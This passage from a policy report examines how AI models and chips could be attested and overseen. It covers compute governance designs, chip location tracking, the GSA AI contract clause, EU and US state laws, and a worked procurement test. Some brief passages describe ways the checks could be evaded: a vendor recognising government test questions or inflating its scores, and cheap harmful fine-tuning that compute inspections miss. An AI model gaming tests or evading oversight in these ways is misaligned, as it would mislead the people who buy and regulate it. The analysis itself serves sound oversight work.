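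For most public services, a mixed rule seems best. A revocation should immediately bar new purchases and new uses of the model, while existing users get a grace period of a few days, set in the contract. Deciding beforehand which services qualify for more time would avoid DigiCert's problem. Automatic shut-off makes more sense for an AI agent that can run commands or move money without approval, because it could do a lot of damage before anyone read the notice.

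### Downloaded weights

None of these measures can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If Alder hosts Heron, it can fix the model for every customer in an afternoon or switch it off. If Alder has released the weights, it can remove the download page and publish a corrected version, but the old copies will run indefinitely on machines that never contact Alder or Northgate. Someone who wants help with cyberattacks can ignore the revocation and may prefer the flawed version.

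A revocation can still help honest users of an open model. The city agency has the files, so it can compare their digest with Northgate's list to confirm whether its copy is affected. It also controls its own settings and could add a filter against the new attack without waiting for Alder.

Compressed or retrained copies are easier to miss because their digests won't match the revoked one. A company using "Heron for Hospitals" would see no warning unless its supplier had recorded which model the product was built from, as proposals for AI bills of materials recommend. Sites that host models could also show the notice on the page of every version known to derive from Heron. Some of those versions would probably still have the flaw and others wouldn't, so their users would have to test them.

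## What do compute governance proposals contribute?

Compute governance means overseeing AI through the powerful chips that large models need to run. Chips are easier to oversee than model weights because inspectors can count them, and only a few companies design and make the most advanced ones. Weights are files, so inspectors can't count the copies, and nobody can recall them after people have downloaded them.

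Some laws already impose duties based on how much computing was used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic), and its developer then has extra duties. A US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both rules relied mainly on developers to report their own totals. Researchers have since proposed ways for the hardware to supply signed evidence instead.

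### Snapshots of a training run

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, published an early and detailed design for checking whether anyone had broken agreed rules on training large models. A government, or the other parties to a treaty, could use the design to do the checking.

1. From time to time, the chip's firmware computes a digest of the weights in its memory and stores it.
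2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and collect the stored digests.
4. The developer shows which training run produced each digest.
5. A checker repeats short, randomly chosen stretches of the run to confirm that each recorded version of the weights leads to the next.

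Governments would also have to track chip sales, because a developer could otherwise train on chips that the inspectors didn't know about.

Random inspection can work because large training runs need many chips. A run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for a month. If a country had a million such chips and every chip had stored a snapshot, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one used in the run. A developer could keep its model and data secret, because a digest doesn't reveal the weights and the checker could work on machines that both sides trust.

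Nobody has built the full system. Step 5 is especially hard because repeating a training run gives slightly different weights, so the checker has to accept small differences. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang, Jia and colleagues found ways to forge the evidence for an earlier version of this check.

### Chips that enforce a limit

Two American research organizations published proposals in January 2024 for chips that would enforce rules as well as record activity. *Secure, Governable Chips*, written by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a secure module on each chip that would check for approved firmware and a current operating license, which the owner would have to renew. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, describes two mechanisms. With offline licensing,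 a chip stops working after a set amount of use unless its owner obtains a new license. With a fixed set, a chip exchanges data at high speed only with a preset group of other chips, so that a buyer can't combine many small purchases into one large cluster.

Licensing reverses the usual roles in an attestation. The regulator or the chip maker signs the license, and the chip checks the signature before it does any work. This removes the need to send a report to outsiders, but it also means they don't learn what the chip was used for.

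A chip may stay in use for years, and the rules may change in that time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, therefore proposes placing a second processor beside each AI chip to check the chip's work against rules that can be updated. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. The second processor could, for instance, sign a statement that a training run stayed below a limit. In principle, it could also confirm that an agreed safety test ran before a model's release, which would be close to a behavioral attestation. As with a TEE, someone would still have to choose a good test.

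### Evidence for an international agreement

Rival states have good reason not to trust each other's chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore identifies six largely independent verification methods that don't all depend on the same hardware. One uses the security features built into AI chips. Two use separate devices attached to the chips, such as a recorder on the network cables. The other three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers.

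A cable recorder could work somewhat like Shavit's snapshots. It would store digests of the data passing between chips. Inspectors could later pick a moment at random, ask the operator which declared task was running then, and have a trusted machine repeat that task to check whether it produces the same data. Both states could examine the recorder before installing it, so neither would have to trust an American chip maker's keys. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of these devices have not yet been built or tested against determined cheating.

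| Proposal | What the hardware records or checks | Who signs | Who verifies | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Digests of weights during training | The chip | Government or treaty inspectors | Design |
| Aarne, Fist and Withers; Kulp and colleagues | Licenses, firmware and links to other chips | The regulator or chip maker | The chip | Design; ordinary devices already check signed firmware |
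| Petrie and colleagues | The chip's work, compared with agreed rules | The processor beside the chip | Regulators or other states | Design |
| Baker and colleagues | Chip reports, network data and other physical signs of use | Chips and monitoring devices | Inspectors from the other states | Mostly unbuilt |

### A signed record of fine-tuning

A smaller version of verifiable training exists. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, and the startup Mithril Security. Their program, AICert, produces a signed bill of materials for a fine-tuned model.

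AICert relies on a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. When the server starts, the TPM records digests of the firmware, the program that loads the operating system, and important system files. AICert then adds digests of the training instructions, the data and the finished weights, and the TPM signs the set. This gives a buyer better evidence than a developer's own list of datasets, because the server made the record during training.

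The demonstration ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and used a virtual TPM, which is software that Microsoft provides. A relying party would therefore have to trust Microsoft as well as the program. The demonstration worked only with data publicly available online and only for fine-tuning, so it did not prove the original model's history. No outside party had audited it.

Aguirre and Millet also overstate what the record can prove. They write that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning used no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoor, but they list detecting poisoned data and models among the limitations. As with Sharif's training record, the digest identifies the data but doesn't show what is in it.

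### Proving where a chip is

Location is the first of these ideas that governments and companies are using on a large scale. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China.

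A chip can prove that it is near a particular server. The server sends it a challenge, as in remote attestation, and measures how long the signed reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the distance d satisfies

d ≤ c × t ÷ 2

where t is the time for the round trip and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second. A reply after one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometers. Each extra tenth of a millisecond that the chip spends signing, or that the network adds, widens the circle by 15 kilometers. The owner can slow a reply down but can't make it arrive early, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one doesn't show that it has left the country. A thief who extracted the chip's key could answer from another machine.

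On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPU computing, to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for verifying the identity and location of its chips. The records are meant for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location from server data and communication delays. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small share of those in use, and NVIDIA has given no start date for the requirement. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), a Georgetown University research group puts the accuracy of such methods at about 20 miles at best. That is enough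 to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not to tell apart two data centers in the same city.

Congress may soon require something similar through the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements, but never put this in writing. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released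 the text of the combined bill, and the Act was not law.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose among mechanisms including inspections, location signals and company attestations. The attestations could amount to little more than the self-attestation form that the US government has just stopped requiring. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random, so a smuggler who knew the schedule could return the chips before each inspection. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection holds.

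Even a strict version of the Act would provide little information about models. It covers chips sent abroad, and Alder might run Heron entirely in Virginia. A perfect record of a chip's location also wouldn't show which model is running on it.

### Mechanisms for models in use

Compute thresholds usually apply to training, but a developer can also make a model more capable by using more computing for each answer. In Ansari's example, an ability that would need 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. None of the thresholds he reviewed covers this extra computing. He therefore rated twenty mechanisms for overseeing models in use: six for monitoring them, seven for verifying the resulting evidence, and seven for enforcing limits.

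The ratings draw on research papers and on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon, as it stood in May 2026. Ansari counted a mechanism as deployable if a major provider already used the underlying technology in a commercial product. Fifteen mechanisms met this standard, including usage records, output filters and ways to cut off a customer's access. Two others need further engineering, two need substantial research, and one is speculative.

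A deployable mechanism may still fall well short of what a regulator needs. Ansari counts reports of test results as deployable because Amazon, OpenAI and Google have offered tools that produce them, but none of the three signs the results. He lists signed test results, the subject of Northgate's sample record, among the things that need more research. Anthropic does sign blocks of its models' reasoning so that its own servers can recognize a block that a customer sends back, but an outsider can't use the signature to prove where the block came from.

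Ansari also classified who might try to defeat each mechanism, using three levels of capability and four roles: the model's developer, the organization running it, its users, and people who fine-tune it or build tools around it. No mechanism was adequate against a highly capable state running a model itself. Such a state controls the building, the staff and the local law, and may have undisclosed chips. A city agency buying from Alder faces a much weaker opponent, so this result matters more for treaties than for ordinary purchases.

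These ratings are mostly one person's judgment. A second rater scored seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. On the other two, the second rater was one step more cautious, and adopting those scores would reduce the count from fifteen to thirteen. Ansari reports an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The score falls to 0.53 if near misses get no partial credit. Both scores are imprecise because they are based on only seven mechanisms.

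Some ratings may also be out of date. Ansari rated zero-knowledge proofs as roughly five to ten years from use, and Solberg's much faster proofs followed within months. They don't keep the weights secret, so they don't fully meet Ansari's definition, but the time needed to prove an answer has fallen faster than his rating implies.

### Why operations are easier to attest than behavior

Compute governance mostly concerns facts such as how many chips a company has, how many operations it performed, and which code and weights it loaded. Engineers can define these precisely enough for a machine to measure and sign, and separate inspectors counting the operations in a training run should get nearly the same total. But auditors could disagree about whether one of Heron's answers helped with a cyberattack, even after reading the full conversation.

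However, regulators can infer little about a model's behavior from these quantities. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If Heron has 100 billion weights and Alder trained it on 17 trillion tokens, training took about 10²⁵ operations. Retraining it briefly on 10 million tokens of harmful examples would take about 6 × 10¹⁸, less than a millionth as many. One H100 could do this in about four hours. Inspectors who checked 300 of a million chips would have a 0.03 percent chance of choosing that chip, and they would learn something about the retraining only if the chip had stored a snapshot during those hours. A system that reliably detects the training of a large new model can easily miss a change that makes an existing model dangerous.

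Compute records can still support a behavioral claim. If Northgate tests Heron on Alder's hardware, a signed report of the code and weights helps show which model Northgate tested. A reliable count of Alder's chips could help a regulator rule out a second large model trained in secret. Location checks might eventually help confirm that the audit machine has stayed in an independent building, but with an error of 20 miles, the regulator would still need to send someone to look.

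None of these records gives a refusal rate, however, so they can't replace a test of the model.

### Privacy, control and older chips

A chip that reports what it is doing could reveal trade secrets or expose its users to surveillance. To limit these risks, Shavit proposes storing only digests and exempting consumer devices. Aarne, Fist and Withers argue that licensing needs no secret monitoring of users. These replies are fairly convincing for training, where the main secrets belong to companies. Monitoring models in use is more intrusive because Ansari's mechanisms include tracing requests to individual accounts. If a city agency used Heron to answer residents' questions about debt or illness, logs for a regulator could contain those questions. Storing only digests of the requests would help, although someone who guessed a short question exactly could still use its digest to confirm the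 guess.

Opponents also fear that a government could use the same hardware to switch off machines in other countries, or that criminals could take control of it. David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that building such controls into chips would give attackers a way in. A week earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over possible backdoors in its H20 chip, citing American proposals to track chips. Supporters reply that a chip can prove its location without accepting commands to shut down. This is true, but if a chip needs a license to operate, the issuer can shut it down by refusing to renew the license.

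*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes NVIDIA's current support for some of the tighter controls as a shift from its earlier opposition. The controls would also give the company more power, because it sells the chips, certifies their keys and supplies the software that determines their location. According to Faisal, NVIDIA still earned $2.4 billion in one recent quarter from sales of less advanced chips to China, so it has a financial interest in the rules it would help enforce. Petrie and colleagues suggest a design that outsiders can examine, and Baker and colleagues would add monitoring devices made by someone else. Either would reduce the dependence on one company, but only if governments paid for independent engineers to inspect the hardware.

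Chips already in use are another obstacle. New software can add some functions, as Fleet Intelligence does, and a cable recorder can be fitted to an existing data center. Adding tamper-resistant enclosures to millions of installed chips is much harder, and smugglers won't submit theirs for modification. The House committee's text partly avoids the problem by asking only for techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. Proponents of stronger hardware expect older chips to matter less as companies replace them. That may be reasonable for training the largest models, which requires thousands of up-to-date chips, but old chips will still be able to fine-tune or run smaller models for years.

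## What can regulators and public buyers require now?

Most chip controls are still proposals, but public buyers can already put terms about a model's behavior into their contracts. The broadest example is a new clause for large language models, 552.239-7001, from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the federal government buy from. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026.

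### The GSA clause

The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It doesn't apply to tools a contractor uses only internally, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

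Its most useful provision for checking behavior lets the government run its own automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors". Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that these tests can cover the live system, with the settings that government users get, and that the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools for them. Alder couldn't meet this requirement by offering a separate, more cautious copy of Heron, although it could still try to recognize the government's questions. The government can also suspend use of the model at any time, whatever the test results.

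A contractor must report a change within seven calendar days if it materially increases bias, weakens guardrails, or makes answers worse or less truthful. The report must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects. But the seven days begin when the contractor identifies such a change, as Zava notes, so the report may arrive long after the change itself. Weeks of testing found no harm from Anthropic's 100-word limit on Claude's answers before the company introduced it, which shows how such a delay could happen. The contractor also judges whether a change is bad enough to report.

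When a contractor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use both versions side by side for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. The agency could use that time to repeat its tests. A company that resells another developer's model has a weaker duty because it can't control when the developer retires the old version. It must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it can. This may still leave the agency enough time for testing. For example, Zava reports that Anthropic gave 61 days' notice before retiring one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30.

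If a system switches between models and records the switches, the clause also requires the contractor to make a summary of them available to the agency. The agency could then learn that the system had switched some of its conversations to a weaker model, but only from the contractor's own unsigned logs.

The clause uses "attestation" for something much looser than Northgate's record. Many contractors build their products on other companies' models, and a contractor must pass the clause's duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. According to Wiley, the contractor shows that it has done so through contract terms, attestations from the subcontractors and records of how it vetted them. The contractor must also report a material violation within 72 hours. If a small company sold an agency a chatbot built on Heron, Alder would attest to the company that Alder met the clause. The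 attestation would cover Alder's compliance but not how often Heron refuses or makes mistakes, and the small company would have little means of checking it. OMB, the White House budget office, had dropped its requirement for self-attestations about software security only nine months earlier.

### The March and June drafts

GSA's first draft, issued on March 6, 2026, went much further. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), the draft would have covered almost any use of AI under a contract, banned components developed abroad and held the contractor responsible for every AI provider in its supply chain. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company selling a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have been certifying that its AI provider complied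 with every provision.

The March draft also barred a model from refusing a request because of its provider's "discretionary policies". Under that rule, a high refusal rate in an attestation might have counted against the vendor. If Heron declined to write an exploit for a government security team because of Alder's usage policy, the refusal could have breached the contract. GSA removed the rule in June.

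Contractors objected most strongly to the ban on foreign components. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell to the government, replied that even American AI companies use open-source components, data and developers from other countries. GSA's second draft, published on June 17, asked contractors only to "maximize the use of" models under American control. It also divided the supply chain into four roles, each with its own duties. The draft was stricter on political neutrality, requiring contractors to "ensure" that a model followed the administration's "unbiased AI principles", whereas the March draft had asked for commercial efforts.

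More than 75 comments followed. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the data company Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. NVIDIA made nearly the opposite complaint on behalf of developers who publish their weights. These developers may never see government data or know that an agency is using their model, so they couldn't comply, and agencies couldn't buy products built on their work. The PSC (2026), another contractors' association, raised the same problem and asked for a phased timeline.

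These companies had an interest in lighter rules, but the problem they raised is real for any attestation requirement. A company that builds a chatbot on Heron can truthfully sign for its own system prompt and filters, but it can't sign for Heron's training data or promise that Alder won't retrain the model next month. If a rule makes one company sign for everything, that company will have to sign statements it can't verify.

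GSA accepted much of this. The final clause drops the four roles and assigns duties to whoever handles government data. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, and "best efforts" to vet subcontractors. If the government ends an order for cause, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25 percent of the order's value.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, responded to the near-disappearance of the "unbiased AI principles" with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Contractors must still supply documents about those principles on request. In the same article, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. That ambiguity would also make such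 content a poor subject for a signed test result, since two honest auditors could grade the same answers differently.

GSA may still change or withdraw the final text. It issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or adopts it through formal rulemaking. The rulemaking will include another round of public comments, but GSA had set no dates for it when it issued the clause.

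### No demand for cryptographic evidence

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) doesn't require a digital signature, a digest of the weights or a report from a TEE. It mentions encryption once, as one way to keep government data apart from other customers' data. A contractor would have had to "certify deletion" of government data in writing and provide existing documents on request, including system cards, testing methods, known biases and performance figures. An unsigned PDF would have been enough for all of these. The duties in the final clause that Wiley, Zava and Will describe don't include cryptographic evidence either.

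An agency testing the live system under the clause would therefore have to take the contractor's word that an auditor's earlier test covered the same model. The agency could ask for digests, but it would have to add that requirement to the contract.

### What vendors must document for federal buyers

The GSA clause grew partly out of instructions from OMB, according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). Memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), directs agencies to write contracts that let them monitor an AI system's performance and risks throughout its use. It also calls for terms that make vendors give notice before adding new AI features. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems, such as those affecting people's access to benefits, before using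 them. If an agency can't see the model's code or weights, it can question the model and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results. A vendor could inflate its score under the second method, and the memorandum doesn't require the kind of TEE or proof that would prevent this.

M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025), applies specifically to language models. It carries out an executive order from July 2025 that tells agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The vendor must provide at least four things:

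- a policy on acceptable uses;
- a model card or a similar document about the model, system or data;
- guidance for the people who will use the product;
- a way for those people to report bad answers.

An agency can ask for more, including test results and details of changes that a reseller has made to the model. The vendor writes all these documents. Agency staff can read them and ask questions, but OMB doesn't require an outside auditor or a cryptographic signature.

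The executive order also tells agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable. This needn't prevent an agency from asking for a digest.

Federal agencies could rely less on vendors' documents by using the government's own tests. In July 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation to grade models in selected areas with test data unavailable elsewhere (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Such data makes it harder for a model to score well by memorization, but an agency would still need to decide whether NIST's areas resemble its own work.

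The two procurement memoranda don't make a NIST score a condition of purchase, and neither does the GSA clause, as its readers describe it. In August 2025, GSA launched USAi, a platform where agency staff can try several companies' models before adopting one. An agency can also use its own test results to choose between bidders if the solicitation explains how. But agencies can't easily share these results with each other. The March draft treated the government's benchmarks as government data and let officials share results with the contractor, but it didn't provide for sharing them with other agencies. Two agencies might therefore test the same version of Heron without knowing about each other's tests. If each published a signed record with the model's digest, a third agency could use both results.

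### The EU AI Act

European law comes closer to requiring attestations, at least for what the AI Act calls high-risk systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or help decide who qualifies for public benefits. A provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling such a system, to check that it meets the Act's requirements, including those for data quality, human oversight, accuracy and security. For most high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself. An independent organization called a notified body takes part for some biometric systems, and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

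The provider then issues an EU declaration of conformity. It identifies the system, names the standards the provider applied, and states that the provider takes sole responsibility for the declaration. It must be machine-readable, and the provider must keep it available to the authorities for ten years. A named person signs it by hand or electronically. EU law defines an electronic signature broadly enough to include a typed name. The AI Act allows but doesn't require a stronger kind that reveals later changes, such as the cryptographic signature on Northgate's record.

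The declaration states that a system complies with the law, which is a much broader claim than a test result. The provider makes narrower claims in the instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy and the metric used. If the provider later modifies the system substantially, the system needs a new assessment. Under the Act, whether a modification is substantial depends on its effect on compliance or on the system's purpose, so a small update doesn't automatically invalidate the declaration. Regulators could treat a changed digest as a reason to ask whether an update was substantial.

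Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products and to December 2, 2027, for other high-risk systems. A European buyer can't yet count on receiving a declaration under the Act, but can ask for the same information in a contract.

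Duties for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have applied since August 2, 2025. Developers must keep technical documents for the European Commission's AI Office, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must report serious incidents. In a voluntary code of practice, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also promised to use independent evaluators, except in certain cases, such as when they can't find anyone qualified.

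The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. It can request documents and evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, with access through an API or to the source code. It could then compare a developer's stated results with its own, but the Act doesn't require either side to sign the results or tie them to a digest.

### California and New York

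California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, and summarize their assessments of these risks for each model. They must state in the summary how much outside evaluators were involved, but they can lawfully report that none were. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

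New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law, and they amended it in 2026. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

In both states, the developer makes the statement, and neither law requires an outside audit or a cryptographic signature. Both laws focus on catastrophe, so neither would require Alder to measure or report wrong advice that Heron might give residents about parking permits.

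### Britain and the Paris Call

Britain has no general AI law, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Central government departments must publish records describing the algorithms they use in decisions or in dealing with the public, but each department fills in its own.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, a statement published by the Prime Minister's Office on November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham says he wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would include risk disclosure and independent checks. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he puts international principles ahead of a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. British regulators are therefore unlikely to gain the power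 to demand signed test results soon, but British public buyers could ask for them in contracts.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, promising outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the Paris Call has no deadlines or common risk limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The signers could agree on a common format for test results without waiting for any legislature, but they have not committed to doing so.

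The statements that buyers and regulators can obtain under these arrangements differ mainly in who checks them. None requires a cryptographic signature.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Who makes the statement | Who outside can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | In effect; formal rulemaking to follow | Contractor and subcontractors | The agency, by testing the live system |
| OMB memoranda | In effect | Vendor | The agency |
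| EU rules for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Provider | A notified body in some cases; national authorities after sale |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In effect | Developer | The Commission or experts it appoints |
| California's law | In effect | Developer | No outside check required |
| New York's law | From January 1, 2027 | Developer | No outside check required |
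| Manchester Compact | Proposed | Not yet settled | Independent checks proposed |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | Companies that signed | Outside testers "where appropriate" |

### A worked requirement for a customer-service model

The following requirement is an illustration that no agency has adopted. Suppose the Permit Office, an invented federal agency, wants to buy Heron through a GSA contract to answer the public's questions on its website. Alder would host the model. Heron would explain the rules and fees but not decide anyone's application. The office defines a serious error as an answer that could make someone miss a deadline, pay the wrong fee or wrongly give up on an application.

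| Part | Illustrative requirement | Do current powers allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fields in the signed record | Digests of the weights, system prompt, filter and test; number of questions and serious errors; what the test didn't cover; test date; expiry | Only as an added contract term |
| Accepted issuers | Alder for the weights and settings; a listed independent auditor or a public institute for the test | Only as an added term, which the office must be able to justify |
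| Minimum sample | 3,000 real questions from the past year, with at most 19 serious errors | The office can run the test itself; requiring an auditor's test needs an added term |
| Expiry | After six months, or when the weights, system prompt or filter change | Only as an added term; the clause requires notice of harmful changes |
| Spot checks | 300 new questions to the live service each month | Yes |
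| Failed check | A repeat within a week, then suspension if the model fails again | Yes, though a deadline for repairs needs an added term |

The limit of 19 errors keeps the upper end of the Wilson interval just below 1 percent. The office would supply the questions, with personal details removed, and the auditor would not show them to Alder until after the test. At two minutes per answer, grading would take about 100 hours for the full test and about ten for each monthly check. The office could let a language model do the first round of grading, but people should review a sample of the answers it passes as well as those it fails.

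Heron would fail a monthly check that found eight or more serious errors. If its true error rate were 1 percent, it would fail about 1 percent of checks; at 4 percent, it would fail about 90 percent. But even at a true rate of 1 percent, it would have about a 13 percent chance of failing at least once in a year of monthly checks. After a first failure, the office should therefore ask Alder what has changed and repeat the check with 300 new questions, while a person reviews answers on the topics where the errors occurred.

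After a second failure, the office would suspend Heron, direct visitors to its own staff and tell the auditor, who would decide whether to revoke the record. Alder would then have 30 days to fix the problem and obtain a new record before the office could end the contract. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA's June draft similarly required that contractors get written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause. For a very harmful error, such as publishing an applicant's personal details, the office should suspend the model without waiting for a second check.

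Because Alder hosts the model, the office would depend on Alder's signature for the digest of the weights. The office could give extra credit to bidders that offer signed receipts from a TEE, but requiring them might exclude the largest developers. The monthly checks would at least have a good chance of catching a substitute model that made serious errors much more often.

The added terms are likely to meet resistance. Federal law allows an agency to restrict competition only as far as its needs require, so the office would have to explain why an ordinary model card isn't enough. It should be able to justify the test, because it can learn little from a general benchmark score about how a model handles permit questions. A short list of approved auditors would be harder to defend if only one or two companies were on it. Palantir also argued that the GSA's draft conflicted with customary commercial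 practice, and vendors could say the same about a demand for signed digests, which few of them now provide. A city or state agency could write similar terms under its own procurement rules but would usually have less bargaining power than the federal government.

If no bidder could supply an auditor's record in time, the Permit Office could run the 3,000 questions itself and sign the result with its own key. It would need Alder's cooperation only for the digests and the testing tools, and the clause already requires Alder to make best efforts on the tools. Other agencies could then check who ran the test, which questions it used, and which version of Heron it covered, instead of relying on a copied score.

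## What gives signers reason to tell the truth?

Suppose Northgate signs a record saying that Heron makes serious errors in fewer than 1 percent of its answers, and the Permit Office later finds serious errors in 5 percent. The signature would tie Northgate to the false figure. But the Permit Office has to measure the errors first, and a dishonest signer has little to fear unless the penalty for getting caught outweighs what it gains by lying.

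### The False Claims Act

The main US law against lying to get federal money is the False Claims Act. A company is liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment or makes a false statement that matters to one. The Act defines "knowingly" broadly. Alder would be liable for falsely telling the government that Heron's error rate was below 1 percent if it knew the rate was higher, if it had told its engineers not to measure the rate so that it could avoid learning the answer (deliberate ignorance), or if it had copied the figure from an older version without checking (reckless disregard). It would not be liable for an honest mistake. The Act also covers anyone who knowingly causes another company's false claim, so Northgate could be liable for inventing a result that Alder used to get paid.

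The company must pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and typically receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* counts a record 1,297 of these whistleblower suits that year. Health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion of the $6.8 billion total. That total includes large judgments still on appeal, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

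The cases most similar to a false attestation involve cybersecurity. Many defense contractors must score themselves against a NIST list of security controls, on a scale from −203 to 110, and report the score to the government. Since 2022, the Justice Department has used the Act against contractors that fell short of their cybersecurity obligations, including some that reported false scores.

| Contractor | Settlement | Alleged or admitted problem | How it came to light |
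|---|---|---|---|
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | $13 million | Stored sensitive data without proper safeguards | Its former director of cybersecurity sued |
| MORSE | $4.6 million | Reported a score of 104; a consultant found −142 | A whistleblower sued |
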